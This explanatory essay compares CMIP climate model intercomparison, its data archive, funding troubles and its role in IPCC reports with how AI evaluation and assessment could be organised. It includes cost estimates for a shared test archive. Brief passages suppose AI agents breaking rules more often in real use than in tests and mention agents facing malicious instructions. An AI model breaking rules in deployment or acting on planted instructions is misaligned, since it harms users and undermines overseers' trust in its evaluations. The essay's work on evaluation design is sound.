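CMIP7's main response is the Assessment Fast Track, which is meant to meet the needs of the next IPCC report without asking centres to finish everything else by the same deadline. A task team proposed a list of experiments in September 2023, consulted the centres and other scientists twice, and made the final selection in March 2024.

The list is shorter than CMIP6's, but running all of it would still be a lot of work for a centre. One optional experiment on air pollution requires six runs of 172 years, or 1,032 simulated years, which is slightly more than all the coupled runs in the DECK. Three other optional experiments, which separate the causes of past warming, together require another 1,548 simulated years.

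The centres seemed fairly comfortable with the list of experiments. The CMIP International Project Office's *Fast Track v2 survey analysis* (2024) found that 27 of 28 centres planned to contribute data by the end of 2026, and only eight wanted the organisers to cut the number of experiments. One centre said it wanted to keep the burden down so that it could work on the next version of its model.

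Other projects could first run on their own schedules under CMIP6Plus, before CMIP7. CMIP (2023) describes CMIP6Plus as a way to support projects outside the IPCC's timetable. These projects can use CMIP's formats and forcing data without waiting for the next phase.

CMIP7 extends the historical forcing data by seven years, to 2021. It also requires each modelling centre to document its model and have reviewers check the description before the centre can publish any data. This should prevent the gaps in documentation that users complained about in CMIP6, though the review can cause delays. In June 2026 the organisers were still asking for more volunteer reviewers to speed up the reviews.

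*Towards provision of regularly updated climate data from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* (Hewitt, Flato and colleagues, 2025) proposes that modelling centres update their simulations of the recent past every year and their projections every five years, to match the regular review of countries' progress under the Paris climate agreement. CMIP would first try this in a "semi-operational" form, starting with annual forcing data, and might later hand the work to an operational service. Research projects would continue separately.

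This is close to what Stevens wants, except that researchers would build the first version. Hewitt and colleagues say it would also need supporting infrastructure and sustained funding. Centres could run an existing model with updated scenarios instead of developing a new model for every round of projections, which would keep the timetable for projections separate from that for model development.

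### CMIP7 in late 2026

The shorter list did not prevent delays. CMIP records most of them in its updates for modelling groups.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 February | CMIP advises centres to rerun some simulations because of an error in the ozone data |
| 14 April | The last inputs for the first two scenarios become available |
| 11 May | Centres were due to start publishing data, but the system is not ready |
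| 1 June | Revised date for publishing |
| 4 June | CMIP announces that the system is ready |

The ozone error was a jump between the control run data and the historical run data. Correcting it raised ozone in the historical data by about 10%. Centres that had already finished these runs had to choose between repeating months of work and using data they knew to be faulty. Four days later CMIP changed its advice on which file to use for the control run. In April it also replaced fire emissions for the two scenarios, because the previous version contained only zeros.

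One centre had warned in the 2024 survey that scenario data delivered in early 2026 would be too late for simulations by the middle of the year. The delay also affected researchers who study the effects of climate change on farming, water and health. In April they asked the centres for early access to historical runs because they were running out of time to contribute to the next IPCC report.

By November, centres had submitted some CMIP7 results. EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026) announced a seminar on data that was submitted "or on the way". The German project had already warned that it might not finish some repeat runs in 2026, so some centres will probably miss the end-of-year target.

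### Seven years and a few months

The historical runs in CMIP3, CMIP5, CMIP6 and CMIP7 end in 2000, 2005, 2014 and 2021, so the phases have been about seven years apart on average. AI developers release models much more often. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, and by mid-November it had released GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of how much AI models can change in seven years. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, which would add about 98 points over seven years. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, only 5 points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. At the rate reported in September, a 5-point gain takes about four months, so an evaluation that took a year to report would often describe models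 that their makers had already surpassed. Nobody knows whether the trend will last seven years, and the November record was already above it.

Climate model results stay useful longer than AI test results because they describe the Earth. A CMIP5 projection may be outdated, but someone in Nairobi can still use it to learn about rainfall in Kenya. An AI test result describes a particular model, so once that model is discontinued, the result is of little help to someone choosing a current one.

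AI testers can work much faster than climate modellers, though. Test questions do not depend on one another's answers, so a developer with enough computers can run thousands at once. Writing the tasks, checking the grades and agreeing on the rules are slower, but organisers can do most of that work before a model is ready.

### A core test at every release

CMIP7's division of work would suit AI evaluation if the schedule were much faster. Developers would run a small, fixed set of core tests on every new model and publish the scores within days. Larger studies would be optional and could take months.

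The next table shows the estimated cost of the core for one model. All the figures are assumptions, including the average price of $5 per million tokens for the model being tested.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 2,000 tasks, five runs each, 20,000 tokens per run | $1,000 |
| Agent tasks | 300 tasks, five runs each, 5 million tokens per run | $37,500 |
| AI grading | 7.7 billion tokens at $1 per million | $7,700 |
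| Human marking | 1,500 transcripts, 20 minutes each, $80 an hour | $40,000 |
| Staff | Four person-months at $20,000 | $80,000 |
| **Total** | | **$166,200** |

If five developers each released four models a year, the core would cost about $3.3 million annually. Organisers would also have to replace leaked questions. Replacing two-fifths of the tasks each year, at $1,000 per task, would add $0.9 million, for a total of about $4.2 million.

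The agent budget is the least certain of these assumptions. With 50 million tokens per run instead of 5 million, the cost per model would rise to about $570,000. Some models were still improving at 10 million tokens in tests by McFadyen and colleagues, so organisers might need the larger budget for some tasks. The estimate also leaves out specialist testing for dangerous abilities, where an outside team might spend weeks trying to improve a model's performance.

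If each agent run took eight hours and the developer could do 100 at a time, all 1,500 would finish in five days. Thirteen people could then mark the sample of transcripts in about a week. The developer could first publish the scores that a program had calculated, and add the human-checked ones later.

The staff time looks manageable by CMIP's standards. A developer with four releases a year would run the core 28 times in seven years. At four person-months per run, that is 112 person-months, close to the 115 that EC-Earth reported for running its CMIP6 simulations. But a climate centre can spread its work over several years, whereas an AI developer would have to do the work in the busiest weeks before or after each launch. Paid staff whose main job is running the core could do this more easily than researchers with other deadlines, which is essentially Stevens's argument applied to AI.

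A core this small couldn't separate models with similar scores, because with 300 agent tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of up to 3 points. The core could show whether a new model was much better or worse than the previous one, and whether it had started to fail in a new way. Measuring how often two models make the same mistakes takes many more questions, so this would be one of the optional studies.

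Organisers should keep the core unchanged for a year at a time, so that models a developer releases in March and September of the same year take the same test. Before each annual change, they could try the new tasks on several older models to find faults like the one in CMIP7's ozone data. Some faults would still get through. If every task had its own version number, analysts could leave out a faulty task and recalculate the scores, and developers would rarely have to rerun the whole test.

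They would also need to define what counts as a release, because running the full core after every small update would be wasteful. The short tasks alone would cost about $1,000 in tokens, so a developer could run them after each update and repeat the full core only if the scores changed by more than an agreed amount.

The optional studies would have their own deadlines, as CMIP's community projects now do. Organisers could choose a date and study the models on sale that day. Some would be obsolete by the time the results came out. That matters less for general questions, such as whether longer reasoning makes agents more likely to notice malicious instructions, because the answers may also apply to later models.

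### Withdrawn models and models kept inside a company

After a developer withdraws a model, its transcripts are still accurate records of what it did. Analysts can rescore them and use them to measure progress, but they can't ask the model anything new. The archive should therefore keep the results and label them with the withdrawal date, so that nobody mistakes them for a current model's.

Testers need the old model itself for some purposes, such as checking the difficulty of new questions. Developers could agree to keep each tested model available to approved testers for two years after withdrawing it. They would have to maintain the software that runs it and set aside some computers, but they wouldn't have to keep selling it. Models with open weights are easier to keep available, because anyone who has saved a copy can run it again.

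Tests that developers run only at release leave a bigger gap, because they miss models that are still used only internally. A developer may let its staff use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. If the leading internal model is six months ahead of the best public one, Epoch AI's earlier trend would put it about 7 points ahead, which is more than the difference between the two records in November.

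The core should therefore also apply when a developer starts using a model widely inside the company, or lets it work on the company's own research with little supervision. The developer would immediately give the results to a government institute or an independent evaluator, which would publish the scores when the model was released or after six months, whichever came first. Regulators could then find out what the model can do before its launch, and rivals would learn something about the developer's progress only when the scores were published.

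A developer could still avoid the test by claiming that a model was only an experiment. The rule would need a threshold that an outsider could check, such as the number of employees with access or the amount of computing the model used each week. The outsider would need access to the company's records, because a public archive would not show that results were missing for a model unknown outside the company.

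## The shared archive and the public money behind it

Results from withdrawn models stay useful only if someone maintains the archive for years after the tests. CMIP's organisers have shared an enormous archive between countries, but they have never had dependable funding to run it.

### From one site to a federation

Through CMIP3, PCMDI kept the archive at Livermore. CMIP3's data came to 39 terabytes, and by 2009 users had downloaded about 470 terabytes. CMIP5 was going to be much larger. Durack and colleagues write that the archive's hardware failed occasionally and that people recognised they could not rely on a single system for long.

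In December 2008 PCMDI, the British Atmospheric Data Centre and DKRZ agreed to build and support the Earth System Grid Federation (ESGF), a network of data servers that scientists can search as if it were one archive. Modelling centres would publish their data at the most convenient site, and other sites would copy it. At the height of CMIP5 the federation had 30 active sites.

Kumar (2025), in *The Next Generation Earth System Grid Federation*, gives the volumes from CMIP5 onwards.

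| Phase | Data without copies | Data with copies |
|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | 39 terabytes | – |
| CMIP5 | 1.5 petabytes | 5 petabytes |
| CMIP6 | 16.1 petabytes | 27 petabytes |
| CMIP7 (forecast) | About 100 petabytes | – |

As the archive grew, the sites copied a smaller share of it. On average, each CMIP5 file exists in more than three places and each CMIP6 file in only 1.7, which means that at least about 30% of the CMIP6 archive, by volume, exists in only one place.

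### How data get in and out

A modelling centre can publish data without sending the files anywhere:

1. The centre puts its files on a data node, a server that makes them available online. According to CMIP's guidance for data managers, it then runs a program that carries out the compulsory checks and registers a description of each dataset.
2. An index stores the descriptions and the location of the files.
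3. Larger sites copy data from other sites. DKRZ's *Replication and Syncronization* describes a program that runs continuously, tests incoming data for errors and gives priority to the data that the IPCC's working groups consider important.
4. Scientists search the index through a website or with their own code, and download the files from a site that has them.

Centres also have to deal with mistakes in data that others have already copied. When a centre finds a serious error, it retracts the dataset by marking it in the index, so that sites with copies can act. In CMIP3, all of one centre's simulations had to be removed because of a bug in its model. CMIP6 had a public service for reporting errors, but fewer than a quarter of the modelling groups used it. Durack and colleagues attribute this to the service being voluntary and the data managers being short of time.

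Copying gets harder as the archive grows. In 2022 the US Energy Department asked for copies of Livermore's 7.3 petabytes at two of its other laboratories, Argonne in Illinois and Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The service contract for Livermore's storage was due to end that September. Lacinski, Liming and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automated, Reliable, and Efficient Continental-Scale Replication of 7.3 Petabytes* that Livermore's system could supply only 1.5 gigabytes a second, so sending everything from there to both laboratories would have taken 58 days for each. Instead, they sent most files from Livermore once, to one of the two laboratories, which passed them on to the other at up to 7.5 gigabytes a second. Software compared every file at both ends and resent any that had changed on the way.

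Copying the 29 million files took 77 days. At the same average speed, copying 100 petabytes would take nearly three years, so a site that expects to close has to start copying its data long beforehand.

### A utility that runs on research grants

Scientists expect the federation to be available whenever they need it, so it needs operating money every year to replace old disks, fix security holes and answer users' questions. But research grants usually pay for something new and then end.

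The federation's partners had no operating money for it at the start and redirected research funds instead, according to Balaji, Taylor and colleagues (2018), in *Requirements for a global data infrastructure in support of CMIP6*. Most sites had little or no formal operational support afterwards, and the national agencies that did pay had different timetables and goals. Some of the essential software depended on volunteers and small budgets. Balaji and colleagues blame many of the faults in the CMIP5 service directly on this history.

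The organisers knew about the problem. In the lecture *CMIP6 and its data infrastructure*, Balaji (2016) complained that agencies funded the infrastructure piecemeal, "as a soft-money afterthought" (soft money is temporary funding, such as grants). Durack and colleagues write that the people preparing the federation for CMIP6 did not expect anyone to fund an operational system, but formed a team of site operators anyway and held five rehearsals in 2018 with increasing amounts of data.

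The arrangement worked better than its funding would suggest, since the federation has served more than 25 petabytes of CMIP6 data. But in April 2025 CMIP stopped accepting new CMIP6 data so that its "scarce resources" could go towards preparing for CMIP7 (CMIP, 2025). Even the modernisation of the American sites began as a competitive proposal, which the Energy Department selected for funding from 2022, according to slides from NERSC (2022), one of the department's computing centres.

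In April 2026 Dunne told the committee that oversees WCRP that CMIP was still concerned about the federation's governance and sustainability, and that CMIP and the federation had no formal agreement. CMIP still depends on the federation's goodwill more than 17 years after the founding agreement.

### The next-generation system

The federation's developers have been rebuilding its software since 2020. In the old system, several sites each ran their own index, and a search covered only the sites that were online. Kumar reports that the indexes were hard to maintain and had security vulnerabilities.

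The new system has two complete indexes, an eastern one run by Britain's Centre for Environmental Data Analysis (CEDA) and a western one run by the US Energy Department. A shared stream of messages keeps them in sync when a centre publishes or retracts data. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) planned to run the American index on a commercial Amazon service that would install security updates automatically. This saves staff time but makes the index partly dependent on a company.

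In early 2025 the new system was due to launch in July of that year (CMIP (2025)), but it did not open to CMIP7 data until June 2026. Meanwhile, the hardware at Livermore's data node, which held the most complete CMIP6 archive, had reached the end of its life. The federation moved the data to Oak Ridge and Argonne before the node closed in July 2025.

The American sites also switched to a new index before the others. From 28 May 2025, scientists therefore had to search them separately from the sites in Europe and Australia, and some data appeared in only one of the two searches (ESGF, 2025).

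CMIP's guidance for data users now lists search pages at Livermore, Oak Ridge, DKRZ and CEDA. The leaders of the team that coordinates the data nodes come from Livermore, DKRZ and the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology, according to CMIP's *Climate Data Node Operations Team (CDNOT)*. There are no plans to add CMIP3 and CMIP5 data to the new indexes. The data are safe in other archives but will be harder to find, which is unfortunate for the African climate services that still rely on CMIP5.

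### Cuts in the United States

For most of its history, CMIP has relied heavily on the American government for both models and storage. In March 2026 Harvey reported doubts about all four American modelling groups that usually take part.

| Group | Position in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| NOAA's laboratory (GFDL) | Planned to continue, but had lost some of its modelling experts |
| NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies | NASA expected to take part, but the White House was withholding money for its science missions |
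| National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) | Waiting for guidance from its funder |
| Energy Department | Unclear whether it would take part |

More than 2,000 employees left NOAA in 2025 through layoffs, early retirement and other cuts. Harvey also found it unclear whether the Energy Department would keep storing CMIP's data and helping to set its standards. The western index suggests that the department still provides at least part of this service, but it doesn't show how much CMIP7 data the department will store.

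NCAR, a laboratory in Colorado with about 830 staff, faced the greatest threat. In December 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, said the government would break it up. He called NCAR "one of the largest sources of climate alarmism in the country", according to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine. He said vital work such as weather research would move elsewhere. Another official called some of NCAR's programmes wasteful, including research on wind turbines and efforts to make science more inclusive.

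Scientists objected that weather and climate research can't be separated so easily. Antonio Busalacchi, who heads the organisation that manages NCAR, said breaking up NCAR would set back the country's ability to predict severe weather and respond to it. A scientist outside NCAR said he used its software every day to help forecasters identify dangerous rainfall.

In January 2026 the Senate passed a spending package without an amendment to protect NCAR's funding. A week later the National Science Foundation, which funds NCAR, sent researchers a letter asking for ideas on restructuring it. The letter covered weather forecasting and observation but did not contain the word "climate". By March, organisations were preparing bids to manage NCAR, and the foundation was looking for a new operator for its supercomputer.

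In early June a federal judge ruled that the administration could not dismantle NCAR. By then staff were leaving, several important projects had stopped and some equipment had been up for sale (Waldman, 2026, *A judge said the Trump administration can’t dismantle a weather research center*). The ruling could not by itself bring back the people who had left. In August an environmental group sued to block NCAR's closure, which it called "politically motivated" (Kusnetz, 2026, *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center*), so closure was still a real possibility at the end of the summer.

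President Trump also ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC in January 2026, along with dozens of other international bodies that he considered contrary to American interests. The order did not remove any data from CMIP, which is a separate organisation. But scientists told Harvey that the country could lose its influence over international research if it left projects such as CMIP.

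In *Cuts, evictions, and job losses*, Sobel (2026), a climate scientist at Columbia University, describes a more general danger. American science succeeded partly because scientists largely ran the system that funded it, Sobel argues, and their control of it is now under attack.

### What the federation protected

The public CMIP6 data survived the closure of Livermore's node and a year of political trouble. Scientists outside the United States could still search the European sites, and no single government could have deleted the whole archive.

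But in late 2025 up to 1 petabyte of CMIP6 data was still available only from American sites, and DKRZ and its European partners were still copying it. Livermore's data had been copied to Argonne and Oak Ridge, which belong to the same government department, so the copies protected it from a broken disk or a fire in California but not from a decision by the federal government. DKRZ's 5-petabyte store was full, so its staff were deleting little-used CMIP6 data to make room for CMIP7.

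A federation also protects only what people put into it. In July 2025, NASA's climate simulation centre told its users to move any data they wanted to keep, because funding cuts meant it would not renew maintenance on its mass storage system (Cowing (2025), in *NASA Center for Climate Simulation Mass Storage System Decommission*). Researchers may lose unpublished work that way even if every published file is safe. Copying files also can't replace a modelling team. If NCAR's modellers leave, its old simulations will still be available, but there may be nobody left to run new ones or explain a strange result in the old ones.

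### What an AI archive would need

An AI archive would be tiny by comparison. The core test outlined earlier would use about 7.7 billion tokens per model, or 75 billion with the larger agent budget. A token of English text takes about four bytes, so the larger version would produce about 300 gigabytes per model. Testing 20 models a year would produce 6 terabytes annually and 42 terabytes in seven years, about the size of CMIP3's archive. Screenshots and copies of the files that agents worked on would add to this, but storage would still be a small expense.

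Most of the cost would be staff. Eight people at $20,000 a month each would cost $1.9 million a year. Storage, security reviews and legal advice might add $0.3 million, for a total of $2.2 million. These figures are rough assumptions, but they show why a funder that pays only for servers would leave an archive in the same position as the federation.

At 1 gigabyte a second, someone could copy 42 terabytes in about 12 hours, so a rescue would depend more on permission to copy the data than on technology. Developers should give that permission when they submit their results, and should not be able to withdraw it later. CMIP's infrastructure panel recommended writing the licence into each data file, so the terms would still apply if someone got the file outside the federation. Transcripts could include their licence in the same way.

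The AI archive would need stricter retraction rules than CMIP's. CMIP lets modelling centres retract faulty data and advises them to take the files offline. An AI developer could misuse that right to remove an embarrassing transcript. The archive's staff should decide on retractions instead, publish their reasons and keep the originals for vetted analysts.

A shared archive for AI evaluation needs a written agreement on who must run it, how much notice they must give before stopping, and who takes over. CMIP has worked for years without one, but AI developers are commercial rivals and have less reason to trust an informal arrangement.

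### Who could switch it off

Each possible funder could damage the archive in a different way.

| Funder | What it could switch off | Possible reason | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government | The site, its staff or work on a subject | New ministers or priorities | A complete copy in another country |
| Developers | Their fees and their future results | Poor scores or falling profits | Several years' fees in advance |
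| A charitable foundation | The next grant | New interests or a fall in its investments | An endowment |
| Several funders together | Their own shares | Any of these | Separate complete copies |

A government can change what an organisation works on without closing it. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American institute into CAISI and complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. Both institutes kept testing models. But if either had run a public archive, the archive might have stayed online but stopped collecting results on bias, much as the plan for NCAR favoured weather over climate.

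The size of the budget matters too. Britain's institute has had about £66 million a year, so a $2.2 million archive would be a minor expense. Congress set aside only $10 million for the American institute in 2024, and the archive would have taken more than a fifth of that. An agency with so small a budget might well cut the archive first to protect its own testing.

Developers could easily afford the archive, but a developer that leaves takes its money and future results with it. Fees paid in advance would solve only the loss of money. A law requiring developers to pay would make the funding more secure, though a legislature can repeal it.

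A foundation has no model of its own to protect, and an endowment would remove the uncertainty of short grants. If the archive could safely spend 4% of its endowment each year, it would need $55 million to cover annual costs of $2.2 million. That is a lot to ask of a donor before anyone knows whether developers will take part, so an endowment makes more sense after a few successful rounds.

Mixed funding is safer if each funder pays for a complete copy of the archive, including the index and enough staff to run it. If four funders instead split the cost of one site equally, losing any one of them leaves a quarter of its budget unpaid. If each funder has a 10% chance of pulling out within five years, three copies that depend on one funder have a 10% chance of all losing their money. With three independent funders, one for each copy, the chance falls to 0.1%. The real risk would be higher,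 because a recession or a fall in AI companies' share prices could affect several funders at once.

Not all CMIP sites can afford a complete copy of its archive, which may reach 100 petabytes. An AI archive of 42 terabytes would be small enough for a British institute, a European university and an American non-profit to each hold everything that is safe to publish. They would still need a shared team to maintain the software, and the team's salaries should come from a reserve that could cover them for at least a year after any funder leaves.

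## From shared results to international assessment reports

Ministers are more likely to read an IPCC summary than to open a file from CMIP's archive. Turning simulation results into a statement in that summary takes several groups of people several years.

### How a simulation becomes a sentence

The IPCC's estimate of how much the world will warm this century went through these steps:

1. Modelling centres ran the CMIP6 scenarios, which are different assumptions about future emissions, and published the output.
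2. Other scientists downloaded it and wrote papers. In *Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models* (2020), for example, Katarzyna Tokarska and colleagues compared each model's warming in recent decades with the observed warming.
3. IPCC authors weighed that paper against others and drafted a chapter, which outside experts and governments reviewed.
4. In August 2021 governments approved a summary for policymakers line by line. For an intermediate scenario, it gives a best estimate of 2.7°C of warming between 1850–1900 and 2081–2100, with a very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5°C.

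The IPCC's authors assess published research and run no models of their own, so a pattern in the archive that nobody has written about is unlikely to reach the report. These authors have a lot to read. Vautard (2025), who co-chairs the IPCC's working group on physical science, counts 796 authors, more than 100,000 cited papers and more than 300,000 reviewers' comments for the sixth assessment. Davies (2026) reports in *IPCC Lead Author Meeting 3* that the first draft of one chapter of the seventh received over 4,000 comments.

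Governments go through only the summary line by line. They accept the much longer chapters as a whole, and the authors check that the summary still agrees with the chapters. Governments can therefore weaken or remove a sentence, but they can't add a finding that the chapters don't support.

### Models that warmed too much

CMIP6 posed a problem for the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report because around ten of the models had climate sensitivities above 5°C, which other evidence made very unlikely. The Fifth Assessment Report, in 2013, had used the models' range of warming almost unchanged. It allowed for some doubt by calling the range that covered 90% of the models only "likely", which in IPCC reports means a chance of at least two in three.

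This time they estimated climate sensitivity from the physics of clouds and other processes, the temperature record, the climates of the distant past, and relationships across models between sensitivity and observed quantities. They did not count the models' own sensitivities as a separate line of evidence.

| Source | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|
| CMIP6 models | 1.8 to 5.6°C |
| Fifth report, likely range | 1.5 to 4.5°C |
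| Sixth report, likely range | 2.5 to 4°C |
| Sixth report, very likely range | 2 to 5°C |
| Sixth report, best estimate | 3°C |

The assessment report also adjusted the models' projections of warming, using studies like Tokarska's. These studies rely on the fact that models that simulate too much warming in recent decades tend to project more future warming. Suppose the average model simulates 1.0°C of past warming and projects another 3.5°C, and each extra 0.1°C of past warming goes with an extra 0.25°C of future warming. If the Earth actually warmed by only 0.8°C, the adjusted projection is 3.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 3.0°C.

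Tokarska and colleagues found that this kind of adjustment lowered the middle projection for late this century by about 14% under high emissions. The IPCC combined three such studies with results from a simple climate model that used the IPCC's own estimate of climate sensitivity. Under very high emissions, the plain average of warming across the CMIP6 models was about 4.0°C between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100. The IPCC's assessed warming for the same period was 3.5°C, with a very likely range of 2.4 to 4.8°C.

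The adjustment has a weakness. If every centre tuned its model to match past warming, as the German team did, all the models would pass the test and it could no longer distinguish between them. It was therefore sensible to also use evidence from outside the archive.

Many users of CMIP6 did not follow the IPCC's example. In 2022 Zeke Hausfather and four other climate scientists warned in *Nature* that researchers studying the effects of climate change were still averaging all the models equally, which could exaggerate those effects. They suggested leaving out models whose short-term response to carbon dioxide fell outside the IPCC's likely range, or comparing models at the same level of warming instead of in the same year. If one model reaches 2°C in 2040 and another in 2055, an analyst can compare their rainfall in those two years. This comparison lets researchers use rainfall results from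 a model that warms too fast, but it works less well for sea level, which depends on how long the warming has lasted.

Averaging can also hide a result the models agree on. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues describe projections in which every model shows substantial drying over part of the land at some latitudes, but in slightly different places. The average shows much less drying than any of the models.

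Modelling centres volunteer for CMIP, and nobody chose the set of models to cover every plausible outcome, so the spread of their results does not measure how uncertain the future climate is. Some scientists treat the spread as a minimum estimate of that uncertainty. The IPCC had reasons to lower the top of the warming range, but an analyst with only the CMIP archive could not have known whether to narrow the range or widen it.

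### Two timetables that pull on each other

The IPCC uses CMIP's results and has also influenced what CMIP simulates. Its third report, in 2001, called for simulations of a wider range of scenarios and more runs of each. CMIP's organisers took this into account when planning CMIP3, and ten of CMIP3's twelve experiments tested how the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues write that by CMIP5, the IPCC's deadlines were putting researchers under heavy pressure.

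The organisers of CMIP6 tried to tie the project less closely to IPCC reports. Carlson and Eyring (2016), in *Contributions to Climate Science of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*, list five goals for the phase, including letting centres work on schedules "uncoupled from, but still relevant to, a single IPCC deadline". The organisers also kept scenarios out of the compulsory experiments. A scenario combines so many assumptions that it is of little use for understanding how the climate works.

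This gave centres more freedom, but little extra time if they wanted the IPCC to use their projections. Carlson and Eyring still expected papers to appear between 2018 and 2020, in time for the sixth report.

The Assessment Fast Track in CMIP7 is timed to meet the IPCC's deadline, and the IPCC's needs also affect which of its experiments modelling centres run first. According to Dingley and colleagues, CMIP asked centres to start with the highest and one of the lowest of seven new scenarios, so that researchers who study regional climate, ice sheets and the effects of warming can use the output in time for the next IPCC reports.

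Scientists still don't know the exact deadline for their papers. The Grantham Institute's *Exploring research priorities for the IPCC Seventh Assessment Report* says the cut-off for literature will probably fall between mid-2027 and early 2028, depending on the report. CLIVAR, an international research project on the ocean and climate, gives 15 March 2027. One may be the deadline for acceptance and the other for submission. For its special report on cities, the IPCC wanted papers submitted by 1 April 2026 and accepted by 15 October. If 15 March is the submission deadline, a similar gap would put acceptance in late September 2027, which fits the Grantham Institute's estimate.

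CLIVAR has planned a three-day workshop in Boulder, Taipei and Tokyo in January 2027 to analyse the CMIP7 runs available by then. If its date is right, participants will have 66 days afterwards to finish their papers. The IPCC's authors met in November 2026 to discuss comments on their first draft. Centres had submitted only some of their CMIP7 results by then, so the draft can have contained very little CMIP7 research.

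### The dispute over the seventh assessment

The dates are uncertain partly because governments can't agree on a publication schedule. In October 2026 they failed to agree for the sixth time, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). They mainly disagree about whether all three working groups should publish before the end of 2028, when countries finish their second review of progress under the Paris climate agreement.

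*IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want the reports by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those resisting, arguing that more time would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of reviewing and let more countries take part. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables remaining after the October meeting.

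| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The physical science report, which relies most directly on CMIP, would appear in April or May 2028 under every option. The dispute therefore matters more to researchers who use CMIP output to study floods or harvests, because their report could come out in July 2028 or nine months later. The technical part of the Paris review ends in June 2028, so only the physical science report would be ready in time under any option.

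In early December governments agreed on a budget for 2027, which averted a halt to the work, but they put off a decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Jim Skea, the IPCC chair, had warned that the panel could publish in time for the review only if governments settled the dates by the end of 2026. Robert Vautard said the work would continue "under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

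### The AI counterparts

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest equivalent in AI to an IPCC assessment. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed that autumn, and a second edition, written by more than 100 experts, came out in February 2026.

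The UN General Assembly created its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which is also leaving the IPCC, voted against. The panel must review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI and write a summary report each year. The first was due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026.

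| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Experts whom governments and observer organisations nominate | Experts under an independent chair | 40 members whom the General Assembly appoints |
| Governments' role in the text | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers who comment | No line-by-line approval |
| Pace | Every five to eight years | About once a year, with updates | Once a year |
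| Runs its own tests | No | No | No |

Governments don't approve the AI reports line by line, which makes the reports faster to produce but easier for governments to ignore. A government that has approved a sentence in an IPCC summary can't easily dismiss it afterwards.

In November 2026, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks within a year. Negotiators on that schedule could draw on only one or two more rounds of annual reports. They would need evidence that lets them compare developers, but the existing reports provide only a limited amount.

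### What the AI reports have to work with

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* draws on public benchmarks, academic studies, government tests, incidents and developers' own accounts of their models. It reports, for example, that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Each company used its own tests and threshold, so a reader can't tell whether these models were more dangerous than others or their developers were more cautious.

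Some of the evidence is more comparable because METR gives many developers' models a common set of tasks. It estimates the longest tasks each model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The 2026 edition uses these estimates to describe how fast AI agents are improving. METR chooses the tasks and runs the models itself, so its approach resembles HELM more than CMIP.

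Nobody seems to have calculated what share of the report's evidence comes from tests run on several developers' models under the same conditions. The share is probably largest for general abilities such as mathematics and programming, which have many public benchmarks, and smallest for the most severe risks, where developers and governments keep many results secret.

Even careful authors can misread results reported in different forms. Suppose one developer reports that attacks on its model succeed on 2% of attempts, and another reports that 5% of attacks succeed within ten attempts. The second model could be the more resistant one, despite its higher figure. If attempts are independent and all attacks are equally hard, its 5% within ten attempts corresponds to about 0.5% per attempt, because 1 − 0.995¹⁰ is about 0.05. The first model's 2% per attempt corresponds to about 18% within ten.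 With transcripts from a shared archive, the people writing the report, or researchers they cite, could calculate both rates for both models.

An archive would also encourage outsiders to write those papers. The IPCC did not have to analyse every CMIP6 run itself, because other scientists had already published hundreds of studies. Far less of this literature is available for an AI report.

But comparable tests can all be unrealistic in the same way. The 2026 edition warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. The IPCC's treatment of the hot models is most useful as a precedent for this problem. If agents rarely broke rules in the archived tests but often did so in companies' incident reports, the authors should give more weight to the incidents, even if every developer had followed the protocol.

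Report authors could also focus too much on the archive. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues call CMIP's results a "goldmine" for the IPCC because they were an easy source of summaries and figures. An AI archive would be just as convenient, but its transcripts would contain almost nothing about AI's effects on jobs, schools or elections. It would also cover only the developers that took part, so its worst result would not set a limit on how badly a frontier model could behave.

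### Whether assessors should choose the tests

The best argument for letting assessment bodies help choose the tests is that they know which questions they couldn't answer. When the IPCC asked for more scenarios, CMIP supplied them, and governments got projections they could use to compare policies. Without that request, modellers might have preferred experiments that taught them more about clouds. If AI developers chose the tests, they would also have reason to leave out any that might embarrass them.

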